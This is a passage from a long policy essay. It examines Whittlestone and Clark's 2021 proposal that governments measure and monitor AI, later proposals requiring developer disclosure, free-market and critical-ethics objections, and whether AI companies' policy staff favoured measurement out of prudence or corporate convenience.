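The paper is least specific about how governments should respond to what they measure. Its one numerical example of a trigger is that if the cost of compute for some projects rises ten- to a hundred-fold, the government should make sure it can fund some researchers to work at that scale. It gives no figure at which a government should worry about danger, question a company or test a model. Hernandez's decision boundary, agreed in advance, would supply one. For example, a government could decide that officials would visit and run a set of tests at any company whose training run was ten times larger than the previous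 year's record. But the officials would need access to the model, and the paper does not propose a right to it.

Another difficulty is that companies publish papers after they have trained a model, and sometimes when they release it, so officials using a register compiled from papers would get more reliable warning of the next developer to reach that scale than of the first. Some companies also publish too little for a good estimate. Three issues before he announced the paper in *Import AI*, Clark covered Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a language model with 178 billion parameters from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. The company did not give the exact compute, saying only that it had run 800 graphics chips for many months. Clark remarked that this was unclear without knowing the type of chip. If "many months" could be anything from three to nine, and the fastest likely chip was two and a half times as fast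 as the slowest, the highest estimate would be 7.5 times the lowest.

Even a perfect count of training runs would show which companies were training models but not which models were dangerous, because particular abilities are hard to predict. In the same weeks, writing about a Google model that produced computer code, Clark called it potentially worrying that new abilities emerged in "a kind of janky, sudden manner". Training compute has since also become a less complete measure of what a model can do. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers can now raise a model's effective abilities far beyond what its training compute suggests by giving it more compute while it works on a problem. An official who counted only training runs would underestimate such a model.

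The register would still have been worth having. It would have been cheap, and a government in 2021 could have used it to find the few companies it needed to contact.

### A measurement body that nobody listens to

Whittlestone and Clark write that their proposal could fail if a government sets up a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government" and does not produce the information that particular decisions require. Its staff could publish excellent figures every quarter while ministers decided without them. The policy staff's theory of change would then fail between its last two steps, with officials accepting a trend but not changing a budget.

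The paper recommends starting with small pilot projects, each meeting a need that identifiable officials already have. A successful pilot would build skills, show how findings pass between departments and help to justify more money. The paper suggests eight pilots, which differ in how easily a government could get the data.

| Policy problem | Pilot project | Likeliest source of data |
|---|---|---|
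| Biased models | Survey AI datasets to see whom they leave out, then fund new data | Public datasets |
| National competitiveness | Analyse a country's research output and direct investment accordingly | Research papers |
| Progress in areas such as robots or flaws in vision systems | Hold competitions | Competitors' results |
| Slow commercial progress | Fund better ways to assess useful technologies | Commissioned research |
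| Changes to jobs | Track the use of AI for particular tasks | Employers and vendors |
| Ignorance of current harms | Keep a national record of harm from AI | News reports, regulators and the public |
| Uneven adoption | Count AI systems or spending in each sector | Business surveys |
| Uncertainty about whom to regulate | Track who controls skilled people, compute, chip production and data | Companies, for much of it |

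Most of the eight projects would help a government spend money well or understand its economy, and a department could start several of them without new legislation. The last project matters most for early warning and depends most on what companies are willing to disclose.

The paper leaves the choice of institution open. A government could give more money to a team that already did similar work, create a new department, or link experts in several agencies and universities through a central office. Whittlestone and Clark planned to consult policymakers before recommending anything more detailed. The entrepreneur Matt Clifford, who had commented on a draft, interviewed them for his podcast and summed up their reasoning in Thoughts in Between's *TiB 180* as "what gets measured gets managed". But Whittlestone and Clark thought that measurement might not lead to management, because somebody with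 authority has to want to act on the results, and they intended the pilots to find that person first.

### The footnote on access

The most important limit on the paper's proposal is in a footnote. Whittlestone and Clark imagine that governments would regularly analyse commercially available AI without seeking privileged access "beyond the information a standard customer could expect to get". They add that they do not want governments to rely on privileged access to companies' intellectual property to meet their measurement objectives.

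This works reasonably well for products on sale. Anyone who can buy or use a facial recognition system can run a set of photographs through it and count the mistakes. A government can do so without access to trade secrets and before its parliament passes any legislation.

But the company decides what a standard customer gets. Clark observed in August 2021 that OpenAI controlled who could use GPT-3, while AI21 Labs gave people access through an automated sign-up form. A government that insisted on being an ordinary customer might have needed OpenAI's permission to test the best-known language model. Anthropic was not yet selling a model, so a customer had nothing to examine.

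The paper goes further than the footnote in two places. Whittlestone and Clark write that some security monitoring would rely on classified data, or on companies and governments sharing confidential information about new threats. They also complain that universities and think tanks that compare countries lack a government's access to national data. They saw, then, that a state could know more than a customer, but they left any disclosure by companies voluntary.

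An analyst can use public data to guess how much better, on average, a company's unreleased model would be than its last published one. The analyst estimates how much more compute the company now has and applies scaling laws. This method cannot establish whether the model exists, which particular skills it has, or what went wrong in its tests.

Later research suggests that the missing information is substantial. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares AI systems that companies sell with those they use only in-house. Users complain about products on the market, researchers study them, journalists cover them and competitors scrutinize them, but outsiders learn about an internal system only when the company tells them. Kwon and Casper call this problem circular, because regulators need information to oversee internal systems and only oversight could compel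 companies to provide it. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial plans and results before a drug goes on sale.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how their models did in internal evaluations, but leave much of this undisclosed. Charnock and colleagues list what outsiders would need to know about a model in internal use, none of which a customer can discover, including its scores on tests of AI research skills, the share of the company's computing it uses, how long it works without human direction, and how its abilities differ from those of public models.

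Anthropic's Mythos model is a partial exception. Before releasing it, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results and reported a large improvement in its ability to attack computer systems. Officials who read the announcement were warned about an unreleased model, but only because Anthropic chose to warn them, and the model was already widely used inside the company by then.

In 2021 the footnote was less restrictive than it would be now, because leading laboratories still published a good deal about how they built their models. It probably also made companies more comfortable with the proposal. But the footnote relied on publishing habits that companies could change at any time, and Whittlestone and Clark had no alternative ready if they did. This problem does not weaken their case for testing products, but their case for early warning needs some way to make developers disclose what they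 are building.

### Where the paper expects regulation

Whittlestone and Clark assume that regulation is coming and ask how measurement could make it work. The first use they list is testing whether systems comply with rules. They mention the "conformity assessment" in the proposed AI Act, a check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. There was not yet any agreement on what this check should involve for AI.

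They worried that if governments stayed out, industry might capture the standards and let companies "mark their own work". A law can require that a hiring program be accurate and fair, but somebody still has to choose the test, the test data and the pass mark. A company that chooses all three can comply without changing its product. Measurement therefore serves regulation directly, and the argument is a good one because it explains why a government with a strong law could still fail without technical staff.

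The 2021 paper gives the state a modest role. A footnote says that in most cases governments would not assess compliance with the EU rules themselves, but only help decide what the assessment should involve. The paper also says that better information would let governments regulate faster and would create tools for acting earlier "with a lighter touch than regulation". It does not propose that legislatures impose new duties on developers.

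VentureBeat's coverage at the time made the proposal sound firmer than it was by presenting it as an outline for government regulation of AI. It described the paper's warnings as applying to governments that chose not to "embrace oversight", but Whittlestone and Clark had written about governments that did not adopt measurement and monitoring. Monitoring AI is separate from regulating it, and a government could do either without the other.

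### Three predictions

The paper ends by predicting what would happen in "the coming years" if governments did not adopt the proposal:

1. Private companies would take advantage of the lack of monitoring to release AI that harmed third parties, and governments would lack the tools to deal with it.
2. Companies would know more and more about AI that governments did not. Releases would take policymakers by surprise, and they would respond with hurried, imprecise and uninformed laws.
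3. Other interests would fill the gap. Most likely, the private sector would pay for measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests instead of the public's.

Publishing predictions took some courage, as most policy proposals do not include them. How they turned out depends on what governments built after 2021, but they have no dates or thresholds, which limits what any outcome could prove. The prediction about harmful releases would be hard to get wrong, because some company was almost certain to release something harmful whether or not governments were measuring AI. The prediction about private measurement schemes is the most useful, because an outsider can check who pays for the main tests of AI and who decides what they cover.

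The paper also attributes some of the problems it predicts to a lack of information, though they might have other causes. A government with an excellent monitoring team could still fail to keep a harmful product off the market if it had no legal power to stop the sale. The first prediction would then come true even though the government had taken the paper's advice.

### Clark's handbook chapter

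Clark developed the idea on his own in *Information Markets and AI Development*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook that appeared online in January 2023. It opens with "Good governance depends on good information". He had become more pessimistic. The 2021 paper warned that the knowledge gap between governments and companies would widen if nobody acted, but in the chapter he wrote that most governments' capacity for a well-calibrated understanding of AI was already declining, just as companies were starting to deploy it on a large scale.

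The main addition is an account of how researchers govern themselves through metrics, which Clark describes as informal devices of self-regulation. When a benchmark becomes popular, thousands of people treat it as the measure of progress and work on whatever raises the score. Clark wants governments to use this mechanism to steer both companies and universities. If ImageNet had scored programs on how evenly they recognised people of different skin colours, for example, researchers might have worked on that problem years earlier. A government could create such a test without passing a law, though the test would have the same weakness as a public ranking.

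Clark acknowledges the difficulty with existing tests more openly than he and Whittlestone did in the 2021 paper. He titles one section of the chapter "Our benchmarks are becoming irrelevant at an increasing rate", and in another he explains why governments cannot yet regulate AI through measurement. He proposes doing more measurement work in general, then coordinating it with what regulators and others ask for. This partly reverses the order in the 2021 paper, which proposed that the first projects start from a policy need. Starting with more measurement helps if nobody yet knows which tests will matter, but it also makes it easier to produce the disconnected body of work that Whittlestone and Clark had warned about.

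Clark's specific recommendations concern infrastructure for monitoring AI publications, which he connects to the idea of "technical observatories". Such an observatory could track only what researchers publish. Two months after the chapter appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset, citing competition and safety. Clark's observatory would have recorded GPT-4's release but not these details.

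### The Ada Lovelace Institute's version

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its report, aimed at the British government, in July 2023. Elliot Jones was the main author, and a research programme of the government's culture and digital department supported the work. The report is the closest thing to a sequel to the 2021 paper. It adopts Whittlestone and Clark's definitions of measurement and monitoring, repeats their comparison with inflation statistics and their warning about hasty legislation, and recommends small pilots tied to policy needs.

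The Ada Lovelace Institute departs from the 2021 argument mainly over access to information. It cites GPT-4 as an example of what happens when companies decide for themselves what to disclose. It reviewed seven existing efforts to monitor AI and found that even Epoch AI, which had data on more than 500 models, depended on what developers published. Epoch's database would therefore miss unreleased models, and more of them as companies became more secretive.

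The institute concludes that governments should use powers that researchers lack. A government could require developers to report compute and details of their training data in a standard form. Companies that rent out computing power could demand documentation from customers who want to train models. The institute would have the government first seek voluntary disclosure of commercially sensitive information, in exchange for advice on regulation. If that failed, the law could require developers to disclose information about any system above a set level of risk, which might depend on its compute or its abilities in dangerous fields. The institute argues that an elected government has the democratic legitimacy to decide what information it needs, a legitimacy that Whittlestone and Clark's standard customer lacks.

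This version of the compute warning also works better because notice would come before a model existed instead of after its release. Officials would draw on companies' financial reports, import duties and export controls as well as research papers, and the government would ask leading laboratories to tell it when they began large training runs. The institute acknowledges that compute may become a poorer guide as developers grow more efficient or build more specialised models. It also says that nobody yet knows how much time a government would need to prepare or what it should do with the notice, so the response remains as undefined as it was in 2021.

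Whittlestone had moved in the same direction. In June 2023 she and Nikhil Mulani proposed a scheme in which leading laboratories would share capability test results and their models' compute requirements with the British government. The government would learn far more than an ordinary customer does, but the scheme would still depend on the companies' consent.

The institute also gives a larger role to existing regulators. The British agencies that oversee medical devices and care providers already know the firms that make diagnostic tools, and can judge what an AI system's score means in a hospital. For models that underlie hundreds of products in different sectors, it suggests a central body that deals directly with developers, so that they do not face overlapping and conflicting demands. It discusses inspections, whistleblower protections and rewards, and an ombudsman to hear complaints,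 and is realistic about what these cost. Almost two-thirds of the regulators in one international survey had badly underestimated the resources needed for a "sandbox", a scheme that lets companies test new products under supervision. Britain's larger ombudsman services have budgets ranging from the low tens of millions of pounds to about £250 million.

Legal powers mostly apply only within a country's borders. The institute notes that companies outside Britain were developing many of the most advanced capabilities, so a British duty to disclose would not automatically apply to them. It still urged the government to start at once. Ministers had promised a central team to scan for developments in AI, but did not expect its first version until more than a year after their March 2023 policy paper.

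## Why the strategy met little opposition, and whom that suited

Between 2018 and 2022, policy staff at OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments for much less than the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted, which was a law forcing developers to disclose information if they would not do so voluntarily. Hardly anyone argued against the staff's requests in public. The staff had serious reasons for asking for little, but doing so also suited their employers.

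### What made the request easy to accept

The companies had almost nothing to lose. Governments would hire the staff, pay for the tests and run the competitions. A footnote in the 2021 paper limited officials to the access a customer would have. No developer would have to hand over documents, delay a release or pay a fine. Binding rules would have given a few rich companies a strong reason to hire lobbyists, but the cost of measurement would be spread so thinly across taxpayers that none of them had much reason to fight it.

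Competition with China made the request attractive to both American parties. In his August 2022 thread, Clark wrote that AI was a real competition among nations, and that policymakers ignored many safety arguments because the people making them did not acknowledge this. Measurement fits this view, since an official who wants to stay ahead of China has to know who is ahead. In June 2025, Clark (2025) testified to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and discussed both AI model testing and export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic had signed a voluntary testing agreement with NIST in August 2024, under a Democratic president, and Clark presented it to the Republican-led committee as a source of "mutual benefits". Anthropic got help from government specialists in assessing threats, and officials got an early look at the most advanced models.

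The appeal to competition has a drawback, because an official who measures AI in order to beat China may treat a graph of rapid progress as a reason to speed up, whereas the policy staff wanted governments to prepare.

The request also needed no new agency. NIST already had staff, a budget and a reputation for neutrality, and companies had little reason to fear it because it could not punish them. In his 2023 reply about Anthropic's policy work, Clark expected companies and universities to do much of the research on safety tests. He thought NIST was one of the best institutions to turn some of that research into standards and circulate it across government. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) similarly offered to help build an auditing framework that "various government agencies" could implement.

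Even so, officials had to make trade-offs. In *Import AI 410*, Clark described the drawbacks of a senior policymaker's options in 2025. Export controls anger a large industry and add to international tension. Voluntary commitments mean negotiating with companies that assign far more people to the talks, and critics then accuse the official of serving corporate interests. New laws require a large coalition, and companies either fight them or try to shape them to their advantage. Building up the government's own understanding is easier, but it takes staff or money from other priorities, and the groups that lose out complain.

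Groups that want the money for something else can win without arguing publicly against measurement. This may be why Clark found that everyone agreed with him but nothing happened. He wrote in the thread that half his job was finding people with vision, power and the ability to stay focused.

### The free-market critics

Free-market think tanks, which resist most regulation of technology, were the most likely to object on principle. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute is one of their most prolific writers on AI. In a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Thierer (2022) argued that traditional regulation was unlikely to work for new technologies, partly because they change so fast and partly because regulations almost never go away. He considered "soft law" the second-best option, meaning guidelines, best practices, workshops and similar efforts that set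 expectations for companies without binding them.

Thierer returned to the subject in the same month as Clark's thread, in the Technology Liberation Front's *AI governance on the ground vs on the books* (2022). He thought soft law had filled a gap in the United States mainly because of the "pacing problem", the difficulty law has in keeping up with fast-moving technology, and he saw this as a reason to rely on informal guidance. Clark started from the same observation. He wrote that AI was progressing something like a thousand times faster than governments were building capacity, which he called "genuine nightmare fuel", and that on current trends a few companies would "rewire the world". He saw this instead as a reason to train and equip officials.

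In practice, the two positions were compatible. Voluntary NIST standards are a form of soft law, so Thierer had little to object to. He keeps a running list of his writings on AI (Thierer 2022), which he started in July 2022 and updated until April 2025. In the titles he attacks licensing, compulsory audits, a pause in AI development and an "FDA for algorithms", but he never mentions measurement, monitoring or NIST. The closest is a July 2024 article on a Senate bill about AI auditing and the "expanding role" of the Commerce Department, which includes NIST. Titles are only a rough guide, but this one suggests that he began to worry about a measurement agency when lawmakers connected it with audits.

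Bronwyn Howell came closer to objecting to measurement itself. Her *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* (2024), written for the American Enterprise Institute, criticised the EU's AI Act and American rules for federal agencies rather than Clark's proposal. She argued that regulators always know less than the firms they oversee, but that with AI even the firms are still discovering what their systems can do. She drew on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, which people can quantify, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Howell counted 767 uses of "risk" in the final EU text, where the few mentions of uncertainty were about the law. The American executive order used "risk" 101 times and never mentioned uncertainty. She expected a "veritable army" of monitors to check documents about risks that developers had already identified, while the surprises came from elsewhere.

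This is a good objection to expecting a monitoring team to forecast which dangerous ability will appear next, and Ganguli and his colleagues had largely conceded the point in 2022. It is a weaker objection to testing models that already exist. Developers could not predict the size at which GPT-3 would learn to add three-digit numbers, but they could easily test for the ability afterwards. A government without monitors would face the same uncertainty and have less information.

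Howell's more practical objection was that developers and regulators were competing for the same scarce staff. She thought that monitors would also need experience of the industries that use AI, so that they could exercise judgement where measurements were insufficient. Whittlestone and Clark had also wanted expert officials, but their paper emphasised technical skill.

The free-market critics mostly left measurement alone, but public debate may make agreement look wider than it was. Clark wrote in 2022 that some people who worked on policy for the most advanced AI wanted governments, especially the American one, to know almost nothing about the rate of progress, because they thought it safer for companies to go ahead alone. He disagreed. People who held this view had little reason to publish it.

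### Why Clark preferred small requests

Clark (2024) gave his fullest explanation of his caution in *Import AI 375*, five years after GPT-2. By then the misuses OpenAI had feared had all appeared, but mostly with much better systems released much later, and Clark thought the effects had so far been less significant than he had expected. The most disruptive use was probably one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-grade text to make money online. He concluded that people who understand a technology can often predict what will happen, but are bad at predicting when, on what scale and how severely.

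He therefore preferred advocating a couple of ideas that are "robustly good in all futures" to relying on a single model of the risk. A licensing system for developers may be a good policy if dangerous systems are close, but a serious mistake if they are decades away. A government that can measure AI progress is better off in both cases, and will find out sooner how close those systems are.

Clark also doubted that governments could have controlled GPT-2 for long. He estimated that training it cost no more than $100,000 in 2019 and no more than $500 in 2024, a 200-fold fall in five years. A licensing rule for models of that size would have covered a few laboratories at first and almost any hobbyist by 2024. This is a strong argument against permanent controls on a fixed level of ability, but a weaker one against rules for the most expensive models of the day, which had become much more expensive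 since 2019.

He also argued that power granted to governments is hard to take back, so whatever they receive today becomes the minimum they will have in future. As a warning, he cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which seems to have discouraged the building of reactors. He increasingly disagreed with proposals for licences, worldwide pauses, new compliance bureaucracies, and burdens on developers who release their models openly.

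Thierer had made much the same point two years earlier, but his own writings contain a counterexample. In October 2023 he warned that President Biden's executive order on AI threatened to put the technology in a "regulatory cage". Less than 15 months later, he wrote that President Trump had begun to undo it. Laws are harder to repeal than executive orders, so Clark's argument applies better to statutes. Government expertise seems easier to lose than government power. Congress, for example, closed its Office of Technology Assessment.

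Clark thought that forceful proposals also create opponents. He suspected that OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 had led others to build and release similar models, partly to prove the company wrong. He wrote that people who believe they are saving the future may "create and equip an army from the present" that fights for its rights.

A dispute in October 2025 fits this argument. Kelley (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had criticised Anthropic's view of regulation in reply to a post in which Clark described his fears about AI. A request for better benchmarks would hardly have provoked the same reply. But Anthropic had also just endorsed a binding law in California, so the dispute does not show whether the post or the endorsement antagonised Sacks.

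Clark expected modest early requests to help later, because officials would listen most to the laboratories that had already helped them. A company that starts by demanding licences may not get a second meeting, but one that starts by being useful can ask for more when the danger becomes obvious, and officials will know its staff by then.

Clark also saw expertise within government as a defence against companies. Boucher, a blogger, quotes a passage in which Clark predicted that, by default, companies would "wirehead" governments (in effect, keep them happy with pleasing signals) and carry out "mass regulatory capture", bending rules or regulators towards the industry's interests. He thought governments had only a short time to build the capacity that would give them leverage. If he was right, officials who can test models are an inconvenience to the companies that make them, and companies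 have less to gain from Clark's proposal than they might seem to.

By March 2025 Clark was less sure that small requests were enough. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 405*, wrote that powerful AI was likely to arrive during the presidential term that had just begun. He listed what he had advocated so far:

- independent organisations to measure and evaluate AI
- government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy
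- investment in chip factories and electricity generation
- better security at the leading AI developers

He called these "no regret" actions because they would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2040. But he wrote that they would "almost certainly not" be enough if it came by the end of 2026 or in 2027. The alternatives he considered were extreme security at the laboratories, compulsory testing by outsiders before release, and loud public warnings or demonstrations of particular misuses. Each would do harm if the forecast was wrong. Staff would find extreme security miserable, compulsory testing would slow development and could provoke a backlash like the one against California's SB 1047 bill in 2024, and officials who heard false alarms would stop listening.

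The argument for "no regret" actions is a good reason to take them, but not to take only them, because a government can pay for measurement and require testing at the same time. If *p* is the probability that powerful systems arrive soon, *b* is the benefit of compulsory testing if they do, and *c* is its cost if they do not, the requirement is worthwhile on average when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. The benefit has to be more than nine times the cost if *p* is 10%, but only larger than the cost if *p* is 50%.

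Clark thought early arrival was likely, so on this simple model he could reject compulsory testing only if he believed that unneeded testing would do more harm than needed testing would do good. He may have believed something like that, since a backlash could discredit later efforts too. But he did not estimate the harm or the good, and he left the question open.

### What the companies gained

Clark's two lists also differ in whom they would burden. AI companies could welcome everything on the "no regret" list. Governments would help expand the supply of chips and electricity, and Clark wrote that some of the measures would equip companies to "build and secure better technology". Two of the three alternatives would burden the laboratories directly, and the third would put their reputation with officials at risk. Despite the list's name, people who think AI is moving too fast would regret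 building more chip factories if that sped AI up. Clark could have drawn up the list in good faith and still left out most of what would hurt his employer.

The companies gained a reputation for neutral expertise. Besides his posts at the AI Index and the OECD, Clark was an expert at the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (an intergovernmental body) and a fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to the OECD's *Jack Clark* page. An official who wanted a second opinion on Anthropic's briefing could have turned to one of these bodies. Clark's newsletter, *Import AI*, also helped. Willison (2025), a programmer with a well-known blog, wrote that he tended to ignore bold predictions from laboratories that were raising money and trying to influence policy, but that the newsletter led him to take Clark more seriously than many other sources.

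In the 2022 thread, Clark wrote that AI policy was anti-democratic, because companies can pay people to attend meetings all the time and slowly change which ideas seem acceptable. People without such a job can rarely do the same. He found his own influence fun, but it also scared him.

A laboratory might also choose to publicise the measurements on which it leads. The evidence for this is mixed. AlphaGo Zero, which topped OpenAI's 2018 compute graph, belonged to a rival, DeepMind. In March 2025, in the same issue as his essay on timelines, Clark reported a study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The study found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was by far the best model. But METR had designed the test, not Anthropic. The bias is easier to see in measures of compute and scale,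 which the policy staff preferred. Graphs of these make the best-funded companies look like the place where the important work happens, whichever company is ahead that year.

Publicising rapid progress can also attract money and staff, since investors and engineers prefer a fast-growing field. OpenAI's need for money grew after 2018, and Anthropic cited "AI & Compute" among its team's achievements when it announced its first funding. In February 2020, The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* summarised a report by Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review, who had spent three days at OpenAI's office and found a gap between its public ideals and its private conduct. The forum post *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general)* reproduces a passage in which Hao described "mounting pressure for ever more funding" and a company obsessed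 with protecting its image.

By 2025 Anthropic's message to Congress was very similar to its message to investors. Clark told Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* (2025) that he would tell officials about the company's $5 billion in annual recurring revenue, and that this was "small potatoes" compared with where the technology would be in a year. That forecast was useful to officials and would also have pleased shareholders.

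Clark's own account of the industry supports the suspicion. In 2022 he wrote that many companies built AI policy teams as a "second line of brand defense" behind the public relations team, and that much of the work dealt with perceived image problems instead of real ones. He accused large technology companies of playing "follow the birdie" with government, directing its attention as a photographer directs a child's. Some companies deliberately kept their policy teams away from engineers, and engineers at large companies regularly emailed him asking to be introduced to their own policy colleagues. Many teams could do little original research and mostly relabeled existing projects.

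Clark was describing other companies, and his own work differed in some respects, since he and researchers such as Hernandez and Ganguli produced new evidence. But a well-informed policy team is better at defending its employer. He seems to have seen this danger, since he wrote in the same thread that nearly everyone in AI thinks they are one of the good people, which is statistically unlikely.

### Telling prudence from convenience

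A policy director who sincerely feared premature regulation and one who wanted to protect the company from regulation would both have asked for measurement, attended many meetings and avoided proposing new duties. Most of what the policy staff did in public is therefore weak evidence of their motives. Their motives also don't settle whether their advice was good. Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a UN office, made this point about a later set of OpenAI proposals in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). She called OpenAI "the most interested party", but said this was a reason to make sure others finished the conversation, not to dismiss its ideas.

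Clark broke Claude's safeguards in front of members of Congress and wrote openly that he was unsure of his policy positions. These habits are to his credit, but they are weak evidence that he was acting against his company's interest, because a company that admits its product is dangerous also advertises the product's power and gains a reputation for honesty.

Changes in Clark's requests over time are more informative. They should have grown as he came to expect powerful AI sooner if he was being prudent, but shrunk as Anthropic had more revenue to lose if he was protecting the company. Between June 2024 and September 2025, Anthropic's revenue grew enormously, and Clark's requests grew too. He told Axios that Anthropic wanted Congress to make AI companies disclose their safety and risk assessment practices, and that it had endorsed SB 53, a California bill with similar requirements. He would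 have preferred a federal law, but said that with little time left "you've got to try some shots". This is only moderate evidence of prudence, because Anthropic already published similar safety documents, so a disclosure law would have burdened it less than its more secretive rivals.

The strongest evidence on the other side is that the staff could have requested a duty to report earlier. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, who start from much the same premises as Clark, argue in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term while they build up their capacity to act later. But the steps they recommend taking as soon as possible, without creating significant barriers to innovation, include reporting and transparency requirements and legal authority to gather information. By their reasoning, a duty to report is close to a "no regret" measure,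 because it burdens developers little, helps in most futures, and gives officials the facts that companies do not publish.

In 2018 and 2019 Clark did not ask Congress to require companies to disclose information, and in 2021 he and Whittlestone left disclosure voluntary. Convenience explains this well, and prudence can too, if the staff believed that even a small duty would turn companies against the whole project, or that there was little worth reporting in 2018. Prudence is a much less convincing explanation for 2021, when Clark and Whittlestone warned in their paper that companies would increasingly know things that governments did not.

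Clark supported at least one legal duty on AI companies. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposed that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators, and argued that relying too much on self-regulation would fail to hold companies to democratic demands. His support for such an obligation is hard to explain as convenience alone. A year later, in his essay on GPT-2, Clark described the same idea as a "market-driven means of doing monitoring" and did not mention that companies would be required to take part.

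Records of private meetings would be better evidence than any of these public documents, because a company that wanted to avoid regulation would be more likely to say so in private. Reporters later obtained some such records about OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels. For the American meetings of 2018 to 2022, most of the evidence is what the policy staff chose to publish, and Clark wrote in 2022 that mostly "the PR-friendly stuff" gets published.

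## Whether measurement took the place of arguing for regulation

Critics of the AI companies suspect that measurement gave policy staff and governments something worthwhile to do instead of writing binding rules. Policy staff have limited time, and an official who has just agreed to one proposal may feel less need to consider a stricter one. The suspicion combines three claims that need different evidence: that the staff asked for no binding rules, that their work on measurement was the reason, and that regulation would otherwise have come sooner.

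### Research that companies pay for

Rodrigo Ochigame worked for 14 months in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, then criticized the field in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019). He argued that technology companies promoted talk of "ethical AI" to avoid enforceable restrictions. He wrote that a government can respond to any technology in three ways: pass no law and leave companies to their own principles, pass a moderate law that requires technical adjustments without much effect on profits, or restrict or ban the technology. He argued that companies tend to oppose only the third.

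Tests for bias are his main example of a technical adjustment. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed strict bans on facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require such tests. Ochigame added that large companies may prefer mild regulation to none, because they can more easily afford compliance specialists.

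This part of his argument applies to measurement. People who test a face recognition system for accuracy usually assume that it will stay in use and that the maker should improve it. A city council that does not want the police to track people at all has no use for the score, and may worry more about an accurate system than an inaccurate one. In 2022 Clark recommended NIST's face recognition tests to the Senate as a model for other kinds of AI. By Ochigame's reasoning, an agency that ran such tests well could make a contested product easier to sell. But measurement can also hurt a seller. Clark told the same senators about Gender Shades, a study in which outside researchers found harmful biases in commercial face recognition systems. After the study, NIST began reporting much more detailed results by demographic group, which opponents of the technology could also use.

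Ochigame's evidence came mostly from the Partnership on AI, a body that Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In April 2018, the month of Clark's first testimony, its executive director told the same House committee that the partnership was a resource for policymakers. That November its staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bill that expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and his colleagues had concluded from their research that courts should not use these algorithms at all. One colleague complained that the partnership's draft treated the issue as a technical problem that better data could solve. The final version did say that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone. Joichi Ito, the lab's director, privately told a financier that the partnership would "water down stuff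 we try to say".

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) argues that honest research can have a similar effect, by comparing technology companies with the tobacco industry. Tobacco companies set up a research council that boasted in 1986 of spending more than $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this work was good, but most of it did not concern the effects of smoking on health. The council preferred to fund basic cancer research and studies of possible causes other than smoking. The industry then cited the spending in court as proof of its social responsibility. It gained from the questions that scientists did not study, so none of the papers had to be false for this to work.

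Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They could trace the funding of 33 who had published on AI ethics. Of these, 19 had received money directly from a large technology company, and 32 had some financial tie, counting support as students and past jobs. They could not trace the funding of another 16, and they warned that four elite universities do not represent all of academia. Their list of 14 companies included OpenAI. They did not claim that the companies were deliberately trying to influence academia, because no lawsuits had exposed technology companies' motives as they had the tobacco industry's.

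The comparison with tobacco companies only partly fits the policy staff's work. Tobacco companies used research to make a danger look doubtful, whereas OpenAI's compute graph encouraged officials to expect faster change and prepare for it. The similarity is in which questions each group chose to address. Clark's 2018 testimony has a section on how to measure AI progress but none on who should pay when AI causes harm.

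Other critics object more broadly to AI research's dependence on companies. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger said that companies pay for ethics research to create the illusion of action and so stall real regulation. Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argued that the industry's dominance of AI research threatens to deprive policymakers and the public of vital knowledge about AI's harms. Hernandez and Clark had similarly warned that universities were losing the ability to check companies' work. Clark proposed publicly funded computing for academics, but this would make them less dependent on companies only if the government did not rent the machines from those same companies.

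Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) come closest to criticising measurement itself. They note that medicine and public health treat a company's paying for the evaluation of its own product as a serious conflict of interest, and they apply this lesson to a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. The objection is strong against a developer that chooses and pays for its own tests, but weaker against Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal that governments control the measuring so that companies could not assess their own work.

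Some readers of Ochigame's article thought he had oversimplified the story and overlooked many of the people behind tech ethics, according to *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021). Others objected that many researchers he might seem to include did not describe their work as "ethical AI" at all. Similarly, evidence that five large companies used ethics to avoid law does not establish that OpenAI's or Anthropic's policy staff used measurement in the same way.

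### What safety advocates think the staff left out

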